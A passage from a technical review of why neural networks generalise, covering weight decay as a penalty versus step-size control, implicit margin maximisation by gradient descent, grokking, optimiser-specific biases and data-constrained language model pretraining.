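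$$s-b\ \ \text{if } d<N,\qquad \sqrt{\big(s-b+\sigma^2\big)^2+4b\sigma^2}-\sigma^2\ \ \text{if } d>N .$$

For b = 10, σ² = 1 and s = 20, this gives 10 with more examples than weights and 11.7 with fewer.

With the best strength of l2 regularisation, the same model's error above the noise level is b − s. With almost no data, the penalty keeps the weights near zero and the error is close to 10. As examples accumulate, the squared norm rises towards 10 and the error falls towards zero. A larger norm here means the fit has recovered more of the true function. So even well-tuned weight decay can produce the growing norm and falling error that Nagarajan and Kolter found on MNIST. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the l2 norm is the best measure of capacity, and their formulas suggest comparing norms only between fits to the same data.

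## Whether training finds the low-norm solution

The theory of representation costs describes global minimisers of a penalised loss, but gradient descent may not reach one. The 2014 conjecture also goes beyond this theory, because it says that training favours small weights even without a penalty. Matrix completion with the squared loss provides counterexamples. The conjecture holds up better in classification, but only for the direction of the weights.

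### Without a penalty, the direction of the weights settles

The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score in favour of the correct class. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so only their direction can converge.

For a linear classifier, the direction determines every prediction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some linear classifier fits all the labels, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

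$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+r(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and the remainder r grows far more slowly than ln t. The direction therefore converges to that of $\hat w$, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

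The reason is that the loss of a well-classified example shrinks exponentially with its score. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first has about $e^2\approx 7$ times as much influence on the gradient. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the examples with the lowest scores affect the direction of the weights, and training turns the weights to raise those scores. Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that vanishingly weak weight decay leads to the same direction. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to many other losses and to linear networks of any depth, but showed that it fails for losses that fall too slowly at high scores.

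Convergence is very slow. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance from the limiting direction shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving this distance takes a million steps instead of a thousand. Soudry and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
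| Norm of the last layer | 13.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error (per cent) | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation error (per cent) | 12.4 | 11.1 | 8.92 | 8.9 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The validation loss rises because larger weights increase the confidence of the remaining wrong predictions. The norm doubles while the error falls, so a small norm cannot explain the improvement, but a margin that grows relative to the norm might. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) makes the margin argument for linear classifiers, for which standard error bounds shrink as the margin grows at a fixed norm.

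### The same tendency in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without biases have this property, called homogeneity. One can then compare networks of different scale by their normalised margin, which is the lowest score on any training example divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow. For the exponential loss $e^{-s}$, summed over the examples, the smoothed version is

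$$\frac{\ln(1/\text{loss})}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

They also proved that any direction the weights converge to is that of a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to a score of at least 1 on every training example.}$$

The global solution of this problem computes a function with the lowest representation cost among all functions that reach a margin of 1. If training always found this solution, classifiers trained without a penalty would have the same inductive bias that weight decay has in theory.

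Training would take a very long time to reach the limit. In a convolutional network on MNIST, Lyu and Li measured a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes with a constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below $10^{-800}$. The margin also grew in a network with biases, a case the theorem does not cover.

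### Why a stationary point can be far from the minimum

At a stationary point of the margin problem, also called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, no small change to the weights reduces the norm to first order while keeping every score at 1 or more. The margin problem is not convex for a network, so a stationary point need not be a global minimum.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two hidden units and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. Suppose that initially the first unit is active on both inputs and has a positive outgoing weight, while the second is active on neither. The second unit then receives no gradient and never changes. Only the first unit contributes to the output on either input, and its incoming weights turn towards (0, 1), a direction in which each input has a component of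 only ¼. To output 1 on both inputs, it needs incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2, which makes half the sum of the squared weights 4. With one unit pointing at each input, that figure would be only 1.94.

The first solution is not even a local minimum, because tilting the first unit slightly towards one input and letting the second unit make up the difference on the other lowers the norm. It still satisfies the first-order conditions because, relative to the growing first unit, both the incoming and the outgoing weights of the second unit tend to zero. The second unit's output is the product of these weights, so a small change to either has no first-order effect. Random starting weights produce this situation with a fixed positive probability. The excess norm can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the inputs are (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the penalty is 100 instead of about 2.

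*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) studies two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. It proves that at a stationary point, each unit's outgoing weight has the same size as its incoming weight vector. The lowest-norm networks also have this property, but a network at a stationary point may use different units from theirs.

### Very wide two-layer networks

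A wide network is much less likely to get stuck in this way, because its random starting weights include many units that respond to only one of the two inputs. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied the infinite-width limit, with starting weights that point in every direction. They proved that if training converges in direction, it reaches the global solution of the margin problem. The norm in this problem is the two-layer representation cost with penalised biases, up to a factor of two.

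This is the strongest support for the conjecture in nonlinear networks, but Chizat and Bach assume convergence without proving it, and they do not estimate how wide the network must be or how long training takes. The full theorem requires smooth units, such as squared ReLUs. For ordinary ReLUs, they have a partial result under an assumption they describe as arguably too strong.

They also prove an error bound that shows the benefit of this bias. If two directions out of 15 are enough to separate the classes, the bound for the lowest-norm classifier contains the ratio of the data's radius to the distance between the classes, raised to a power of about 2.5. The power is about 9 when only the output layer is trained, which gives a kernel method. In experiments with 1,000 hidden ReLUs on data of this kind, training both layers gave lower test errors than training the output layer alone.

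### A small penalty acts after the data are fitted

With the squared loss, the weights can settle at a finite point, and weight decay then has a separate and slower effect. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyse gradient flow with a small decay rate ρ:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla\,\text{loss}(w)-\rho\,w .$$

They prove that as the weight decay ρ goes to zero, training splits into two phases. In the first, the decay is negligible, and the weights follow the unpenalised path to a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, typically a perfect fit. In the second, over a time of order 1/ρ, the weights drift noticeably along the set of perfect fits, always in the direction within the set that reduces their norm fastest.

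*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a similar result and illustrates it with a three-weight model, $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$. The only training example has all three inputs equal to 1 and a target of 3, so the perfect fits form the plane $w_1+w_2+w_3=3$. The gradient of the squared error always has three equal components, so it is perpendicular to this plane.

Suppose the weights start at (2, 0, −2), whose sum is 0, and that ρ is 0.001. The loss gradient pushes all three weights up by the same amount, and by time 1 they are very close to (3, 1, −1), which fits the example. Decay now pulls each weight towards zero. Whenever their sum falls slightly below 3, the loss pushes all three up again, which cancels the part of the decay that points away from the plane. The part that lies in the plane meets no resistance, and the weights follow

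$$\big(1+2e^{-\rho t},\;1,\;1-2e^{-\rho t}\big).$$

At time 1,000 the weights are about (1.74, 1, 0.26), and by the end each is less than 0.0002 below 1. The sum of their squares falls from 11 to 3, while the model fits the training example almost perfectly throughout.

The model's predictions on new inputs change. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the weights (3, 1, −1) give 2, while (1, 1, 1) gives 6, the correct sum. The model learns to add from a single training example, but only long after it has fitted that example.

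### Grokking

Grokking, the late jump in test accuracy, is a delay of this kind. Power and colleagues coined the name in 2022, when they saw the effect in a small transformer trained with weight decay on modular addition. According to Boursier and colleagues, the network first fits the training data perfectly with large weights, then improves on test data as the norm slowly decreases.

They tested this account on matrix completion. The true 20-by-20 matrix had rank three, and the model was trained on half of its entries. They wrote the unknown matrix as $UV^\top$, where U and V each had ten columns and random starting entries of ordinary size, and set ρ to 0.001. By time 1, the training loss had dropped sharply and the singular values had become large. From about time 100, all but three began to shrink. By time 10,000, the remaining three matched the true ones, and the model had recovered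 the hidden entries. The penalty on U and V amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, so the theory predicts this drift towards low rank. The theorem does not cover ReLUs, but a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units behaved similarly on ten points from a sum of three ReLUs. It fitted the points by about time 1 but did not reach a fit with few kinks until about time 100,000.

Musat applied the idea to addition modulo 37. The network had 512 hidden units, and the training set contained 70 per cent of the 703 pairs of numbers. Musat moved the first layer along the predicted path and always gave the second layer the smallest weights that fitted the training data exactly, instead of training the network in the usual way. The training loss was therefore zero from the start. Test accuracy stayed at chance level for the first 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000.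 In smaller networks with ordinary training, Musat compared each update with the direction that would reduce the norm fastest while still fitting the training data exactly. The two agreed most closely while the test error was falling.

The delay depends on where training starts. From (0, 0, 0), the three-weight model would go straight to (1, 1, 1), since the first perfect fit it reached would already have the smallest norm. With large starting weights, the first perfect fit is more likely to have a norm well above the minimum, so weight decay has to shrink the weights further.

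However, a falling norm does not explain every case. Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not address test error. If the true rule in the three-weight model were $y=3x_1$, the same training example would still be correct, but the drift towards (1, 1, 1) could make predictions worse.

Networks can also grok without weight decay, as Boursier and colleagues acknowledge. Chizat and Bach published an example in 2020, before the effect was named. They gave a wide two-layer network very large starting weights (standard deviation 40) and trained it on a classification task with small initial steps. At first its hidden units hardly changed relative to their size, so the network behaved like a kernel method and approached the kernel's maximum-margin classifier. The hidden units adapted only later, and the network then moved to the classifier with the lowest representation cost relative to its margin.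 The norm of the weights grows without limit in such a run, so a falling norm cannot be the cause of the grokking.

Several researchers, including Kumar and colleagues in 2024, therefore describe grokking as a late change from nearly fixed features to learned ones. Weight decay can cause this change, which tends to come later and less abruptly without it. In classification, the two accounts are partly compatible, because if the normalised margin grows, the norm needed for a margin of 1 falls even as the actual norm rises.

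### Other optimisers favour other norms

Gradient descent favours the l2 norm because, among all steps of a given l2 length, it takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. If one instead limits the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Gunasekar and colleagues showed in 2018 that in linear classifiers each such rule maximises the margin relative to its own norm. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends this to homogeneous networks, but again guarantees only stationary points.

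A linear classifier with one training input, (2, 1), and label 1 shows the effect. Among the weights that give this input a score of 1, (0.4, 0.2) has the smallest l2 norm and (⅓, ⅓) has the smallest largest absolute weight. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves in the direction of (0.4, 0.2) and sign descent moves in the direction of (⅓, ⅓). Both solutions fit the training example, but they give the input (−1, 1.5) scores of −0.1 and about 0.17, so they predict different classes for it.

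Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so its steps resemble sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, averages recent gradients into a matrix $USV^\top$ and takes a step in the direction $UV^\top$, which makes all non-zero singular values of the step equal. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved what both favour in classification without weight decay:

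| Optimiser | Size it keeps small, relative to the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| Adam | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any weight matrix |

Their theorem assumes that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin, and that the learning rate η falls quickly enough (faster than $t^{-1/2}$ for two layers) but not so quickly that training stalls. It applies to smooth units such as squared ReLUs. The proof extends to ordinary ReLUs under a further condition, which did not seem to hold in their ReLU experiments.

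The measured margins nevertheless agreed with the theory for both kinds of unit. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached $10^{-8}$, with ten random starts for each optimiser. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest margin relative to the l2 norm, Muon the largest relative to its own norm, and Adam and a version of sign descent the largest relative to the biggest weight. It is still an open question whether these results can be used to choose an optimiser whose solutions generalise better.

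A 2021 theorem concluded that Adam, like gradient descent, maximises the l2 margin. The theorem included the tiny constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. As the loss vanishes, the gradients eventually become smaller than this constant, and Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent. In practice training usually ends long before that, so Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out.

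Weight decay does not restore the l2 preference under Adam if it shrinks the weights directly, as in AdamW. Xie and Li (2024), cited by Gronich and Vardi, showed that AdamW's limit points are stationary points of the loss subject to a cap on the largest absolute weight. With learning rate η and decay coefficient ρ, Adam moves a weight by at most about η per step on average, and decay shrinks it by ηρ times its size, so the two balance at a size of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, no weight can stay above about 10.

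The sum of squares favours few active units in two-layer networks. A cap on the largest weight does not penalise extra units, and spreading a function over more of them allows each weight to be smaller. Muon's norm similarly depends only on the largest singular value, so removing the smaller ones does not reduce the norm, and the reason for preferring low rank disappears. The results on few kinks, few directions and few dimensions therefore do not automatically apply to networks trained with these optimisers.

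### What is known about global minima

Fully connected linear networks have the strongest guarantee. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for such networks of any depth, gradient flow converges to the global solution of the margin problem once it classifies every example correctly.

Vardi and colleagues prove that training two-layer ReLU networks of finite width leads to a local minimum of the margin problem if, in the limit, every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example. This may not be a global minimum. For networks with three or more layers and sparse connections, the same condition does not ensure even a local minimum. In one example, a diagonal network has the single training input (1, 1) and all its weights start at 1, so the chains of weights from the two inputs remain equal throughout training. At three layers the penalty is then 1.26, although using only one chain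 would reduce it to 1. The starting weights in this example are perfectly symmetric, and Vardi and colleagues do not estimate how often random starting weights would lead to such points.

A weaker property still holds for deep ReLU networks under the same condition. Each layer is a local minimum of its own margin problem when all other layers are fixed, so any small improvement must change at least two layers at once.

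With weight decay, the guarantees are similar. For infinitely wide two-layer networks, Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that training reaches a global minimum if the loss is convex, the starting weights are varied enough and training converges to finite weights. For finite smooth networks in regression, Boursier and colleagues guarantee only that as the weight decay strength ρ goes to zero, the end points of training approach stationary points of the norm on the set of perfect fits. If the slow drift leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with small ρ stays close to that minimum.

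None of these theorems guarantees that training reaches a global minimum for deep ReLU networks, with or without a penalty. Ongie and Parhi prove that N² units per layer are enough to attain the lowest penalised loss, but not that gradient descent will find a network that attains it.

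## Weight decay in modern training: regulariser or step-size control

In the theory of representation costs, weight decay is a penalty that selects one function among those that fit the data. Most large networks now contain normalisation layers, which weaken this account by cancelling the scale of the weights before them. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of each unit's weights separately. Layer normalisation rescales a whole layer's signals together for each example, so it cancels only the common scale of the layer's weights.

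Weights are scale-invariant if rescaling them by a positive factor leaves the network's function unchanged. They can therefore be made arbitrarily small, so they add practically nothing to the representation cost of any function. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) concluded that the l2 penalty still shrinks these weights, but that this changes the speed of training rather than making the function simpler.

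### A two-line calculation

Write the weights as $w=r\,u$, where r is their norm and u, of length 1, is their direction. Scale invariance means that the loss ℓ depends only on u. Its gradient at $r\,u$ is then 1/r times its gradient at u, because a change of fixed size turns a longer vector less. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore gives

$$r\,u\;\to\;r\,u-\frac{\eta}{r}\,\nabla\ell(u),$$

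$$u\;\to\;u-\frac{\eta}{r^2}\,\nabla\ell(u),$$

where the second line is the first divided by r. The direction moves as if the learning rate were η/r², which is known as the effective learning rate. Halving the norm quadruples it, so weight decay makes training take larger steps. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, and its effective learning rate is η/r.

Moving along w does not change the loss, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared norm. Without decay, the norm can only grow and the effective learning rate keeps falling. If every step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηρ, it removes about 2ηρr², and the two effects balance when

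$$\eta^2\|g\|^2=2\eta\rho\,r^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\eta\|g\|}{r}=\sqrt{2\eta\rho}.$$

The last ratio is the angle, in radians, by which the weights turn at each step. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same value for the effective learning rate. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6°, whatever the size of the gradients.

For scale-invariant weights, the gradient and the decay term are perpendicular at every point, so they cannot cancel unless the weights are zero. They balance only on average, and theorems that derive low rank from their cancellation at a stationary point therefore do not apply. A decay step also leaves the ratios between a matrix's singular values unchanged. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) proposes a decay based on the nuclear norm, which does change these ratios.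 In preliminary experiments on modular addition, this decay lowered the rank of attention matrices and sped up grokking.

### Decoupled weight decay

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights directly. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analysed it with a simplified model in which noise dominates the gradients. A vector of C scale-invariant weights then settles at a norm of about

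$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta\,C}{2\rho}} .$$

With learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay ρ = 0.1, a unit with 1,000 incoming weights ends up with a weight norm of about 2.2, and the squared norm approaches its final value over roughly 1/(2ηρ) = 5,000 steps. The training data do not appear in the formula, which is another reason raw norms are unreliable measures of complexity.

Under AdamW, the weight vectors of all units eventually rotate at the same average rate. Under Adam with an l2 penalty added to the loss, the rate depends on the size of each unit's gradients, so some units rotate faster than others. Kosson and colleagues attribute part of AdamW's advantage to this difference. When they controlled the rotation directly, they obtained its benefits without using weight decay, and had much less need to start training with a low learning rate.

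Van Laarhoven had run a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a batch-normalised network trained for 100 epochs. When the weights were rescaled to norm 1 after every step, the penalty's strength barely affected test error unless the penalty was very large.

### One pass over fresh text

Language models that see each piece of training text only once have little opportunity to overfit, yet a weight decay of 0.1 is standard.

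In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) attributed the benefit of weight decay in training GPT-2 to its effect on the step size. In their 124-million-weight model, the gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without decay, but decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss. They then trained without decay and adjusted the learning rate so that its ratio to the weight norm, η/‖w‖, followed the same course as in the runs with decay, and the loss curves matched throughout.

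The matched runs worked only with 32-bit numbers. They diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. Weight decay therefore also helps keep low-precision training stable. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay slowed the rise in the curvature of the loss in small networks.

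Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured the match more precisely in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (August 2026). They changed only the learning rate of a run without decay to match a run with a decay of 0.1. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, compared with 0.011 when only the random starting weights changed and 0.016 when only the order of the data changed. Matching a run with decay to one without it led to the same conclusion. When they prescribed different norms and learning rates with the same ratio, all 26 comparisons agreed to within 0.005, across several architectures and optimisers and up to a billion weights.

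Scale invariance alone does not explain this agreement. Because transformers use residual blocks, the scale of many weight matrices affects the function. Liu and colleagues also found that the match worsened when they froze the adjustable factors in the normalisation layers, although freezing them makes the network more scale-invariant. They leave the cause open.

Their account does explain why runs with weight decay often have a higher loss at first and overtake the others late in training. Larger steps make faster progress but add more noise, and the noise fades once the steps shrink. To test this, they imitated the early part of a run with a decay of 0.3, then let the norms grow faster than in that run. The final loss was lower still, so the benefit did not come from a small final norm.

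The benefit of weight decay can appear long after the decay ends. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, applied decay to a model with 1.4 billion weights for the first 44 per cent of training. When they switched it off, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than without decay. It drew level after 73 per cent of training and finished 0.028 lower. In a smaller model, they recorded the size of each step relative to the weights and reused these relative sizes in runs that held every norm fixed. These runs reproduced the benefit of early decay (0.022, compared with 0.017 originally), and most of it came from steps taken after the decay had ended.

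If weight decay only controls step size, other ways of controlling step size should be able to replace it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) introduces Hyperball, which fixes the norms of the weight matrices and of their updates, and presents it as a proof of concept for training without weight decay.

### Many passes over images

Weight decay can also lower test error when networks train on the same data many times. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a residual network on between 10,000 and 5 million images, with the same total amount of training in each case. On the small sets, which were repeated up to 500 times, weight decay lowered the test error even though the network still fit the training data perfectly.

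They do not attribute this to smaller weights. In one comparison, runs with the same decay but different initial learning rates ended with the same training loss and the same norm, and hence the same regularised loss, but different test errors. The regularised loss alone therefore cannot account for the test error. This does not refute the theory of representation costs, because these networks contain normalisation layers, so equal norms do not imply equal representation costs.

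D'Angelo and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by combining step size with noise. Under cross-entropy, decay stops the weights from growing endlessly, so the loss stays above zero and the gradients on individual batches keep fluctuating. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the weights. In their experiments, this sensitivity fell as the product ηρ increased, and settings with the same product gave similar test errors. On one image collection, the best product was about 0.005, and test error rose on either side of it. On this account, weight decay regularises through the noise in training rather than through the norm.

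### Many passes over scarce text

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers increasingly have reason to train on the same data repeatedly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, even after tuning the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. When they tuned the decay as well, larger models always did better. The table shows the best settings, with the product ηρ added.

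| Weights | Passes | Learning rate η | Decay ρ | Product ηρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

The benefit of tuned decay looks like classical regularisation, and their results from averaging the predictions of several models also suggest this. The best models to average had less decay and more passes over the data than the best single model. Averaging already reduces the errors that come from overfitting, so each model needs less protection against it.

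The step-size account may still hold even though tuning the learning rate did not make up for weak decay. Matching the product in the last row with a decay of 0.1 would take a learning rate of 0.032, at which training might be unstable. The tuning also used only one shape of learning-rate schedule, whereas Liu and colleagues had to adjust the rate throughout training to imitate decay.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured overfitting across hundreds of models with up to a billion weights. They fitted the test loss with the usual terms for model size and amount of training, plus a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form the penalty is

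$$P\times\text{repeated passes}\times\frac{\text{number of weights}}{\text{number of distinct tokens}} .$$

Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the fitted coefficient P by about 70 per cent. With a single pass over the data, however, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. It helped only when the budget was large relative to the data. With 250 million distinct tokens, for example, the two settings were about equal at 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At 10¹⁹, the stronger decay lowered the loss from 3.14 to 3.01, with model size and number of passes chosen separately for each setting.

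Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate for both strengths of decay. By the equilibrium formula, a tenfold increase in decay makes the relative steps about three times larger, so the 70 per cent is the combined effect of changing the penalty and the step size.

A comparison with another kind of language model gives further evidence of regularisation. Autoregressive models predict text from left to right, while diffusion models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models do better when data are scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this with 100 million tokens and a decay of 0.1, then repeated the comparison with much stronger decay. These are the test losses for models with 257 million weights:

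| Model | Decay of 0.1 | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion losses are upper bounds, so the small difference in the last column does not show which model is better. But most of the earlier advantage of diffusion models came from weak regularisation of the autoregressive models they were compared with. Strong decay helped the autoregressive model almost four times as much as the diffusion model, which is expected if random masking already prevents some overfitting. Even with strong decay, adding masked inputs to autoregressive training lowered the loss by a further 0.006 to 0.03, which Xu and colleagues estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct data.

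*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that weight decay brings little benefit when diffusion models train for one pass over the data, but is useful in long runs with many passes.

### The best decay depends on what comes next

Developers usually choose weight decay by the loss at the end of pretraining, but most language models are then fine-tuned, or trained for a shorter period on particular tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the weight decay used in pretraining and tested the models again after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems.

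| Model | Tokens per weight | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 and 1 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In all but one case, a model with a slightly worse pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning. Decay therefore affects something that the pretraining loss does not measure, which is why Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the loss. Two models with matching loss curves may have learned different features.

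Text was not scarce in the runs in the table, yet in most of them the weight decay that gave the best pretraining loss was well above 0.1. A high optimal value is therefore not in itself a sign of overfitting, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the large values found with repeated data.

### Where the two accounts disagree

If weight decay acts as a penalty on the function the network learns, its best strength should rise as the same data are repeated more times, even at a constant step size. If it acts only through the step size, its best strength should change only to the extent that the best step size does.

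In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) tuned learning rate and weight decay together for 110 combinations of model size, data size and number of passes. In their fitted formulas, the best decay grows with the number of passes to the power 0.66, but its product with the learning rate grows only to the power 0.12. Going from 2 to 32 passes raises the best decay about sixfold and the product by only 40 per cent. At equilibrium, the relative steps would be less than a fifth larger, while the weights would be about five times smaller. This favours the penalty account, since the best norm changes far more than the best step size. But the calculation assumes that training reaches equilibrium, and a lower learning rate also slows any parameters that are not decayed.

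| Situation | Decay as a penalty | Decay as step-size control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over fresh text | Little benefit | Lower loss, which a changed learning rate reproduces | Agrees with step-size control |
| More passes over the same text | Best decay rises at constant step size | Best decay follows the best step size | Leans towards a penalty |
| Repeated text, equal relative steps, different norms | Larger weights overfit more | Equal overfitting | No direct test |

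The experiment in the last row would combine the methods of Liu and colleagues with the data of Kim and colleagues. It would train two models on repeated text, one with a decay of 3.2 and one without decay but with the same relative step sizes, and compare their test losses. If the second model overfitted more, the norm itself would matter. If it overfitted as little as the first, decay would still be a regulariser, but it would work through the size of the steps, as D'Angelo and colleagues propose for images. Fine-tuning both models would show whether matching the step sizes also reproduces the benefit that Han and colleagues found.

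## Other explanations of what generalisation depends on

If weight decay helps partly by controlling the size of training steps, small weights may not be the reason networks predict well. According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data already predict well, so nearly any training method would work. According to the flatness view, gradient descent with large steps can settle only where the training loss curves gently, which restricts it to simple functions.

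### Guessing weights at random

Guess-and-check tests the volume hypothesis directly by redrawing all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that this matched the test accuracy of SGD for LeNet, a convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, trained on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Much larger training sets are impractical, because guessing 32 two-class labels correctly at random takes about 4 billion attempts on average. The result is surprising because LeNet can also fit the training images with weights that misclassify all 10,000 test images.

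Chiang and colleagues found the match with SGD only when they compared networks with similar training losses, calculated after dividing each layer's weights by their norm. Without this grouping, SGD did much better. At a fixed norm, a lower loss generally means larger margins, so the match is compatible with the norm-based view. SGD may have done better because it reached larger margins relative to the norm.

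Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These made the scores so large that the loss and its gradient almost vanished once the network classified the training images correctly, so SGD stopped with small margins. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent from these weights, and guessing reached 82.8 per cent. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guessing hardly changed, because rescaling a whole layer does not affect which class has the highest score. SGD also improved nearly all the networks that guessing had found.

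Peleg and Hein then varied the width of three kinds of network. Wider networks had larger margins and better test accuracy under SGD, but width barely helped guessing. In these experiments, the benefit of width that prompted the 2014 conjecture therefore came from the optimiser. Extra layers made guessing less accurate and did not improve accuracy under SGD, so the effect of depth came mainly from the architecture. Peleg and Hein expect depth to help with more data.

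### Why simple functions take up more room

The best theoretical support for the volume hypothesis is a counting argument. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and a small network with w units per layer computes the true function. A larger network with D layers of W units can contain a copy of the small one. This requires fixing only the weights leading into the copied units, about wWD in all, with those from unused units set to zero. The remaining weights are free, so a random draw of the weights computes the true function with probability at least about $Q^{-wWD}$.

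A function with error ε fits N random examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Once εN is well above wWD ln Q, networks with the true function far outnumber those with an error above ε among the exact fits. A random exact fit therefore has an error of at most about

$$\frac{wWD\ln Q}{N}.$$

For W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, wWD is 100,000, although the network has about 10 million weights.

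Buzaglo and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024 for weights from a finite set. Continuous weights are practically never exactly zero, so the small network must still work when all its weights are slightly wrong. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the proof to continuous weights, but the bound gains a further factor of up to roughly the small network's depth. The paper also allows a fraction q of the labels to be wrong. Its bound on the error is then about Wq, where W is the width, up to logarithmic factors and for suitable numbers of examples and layers. At a width of 1,000, this bound is uninformative if one label in a thousand is wrong. Both bounds grow with width, so they do not explain why wider networks often do better.

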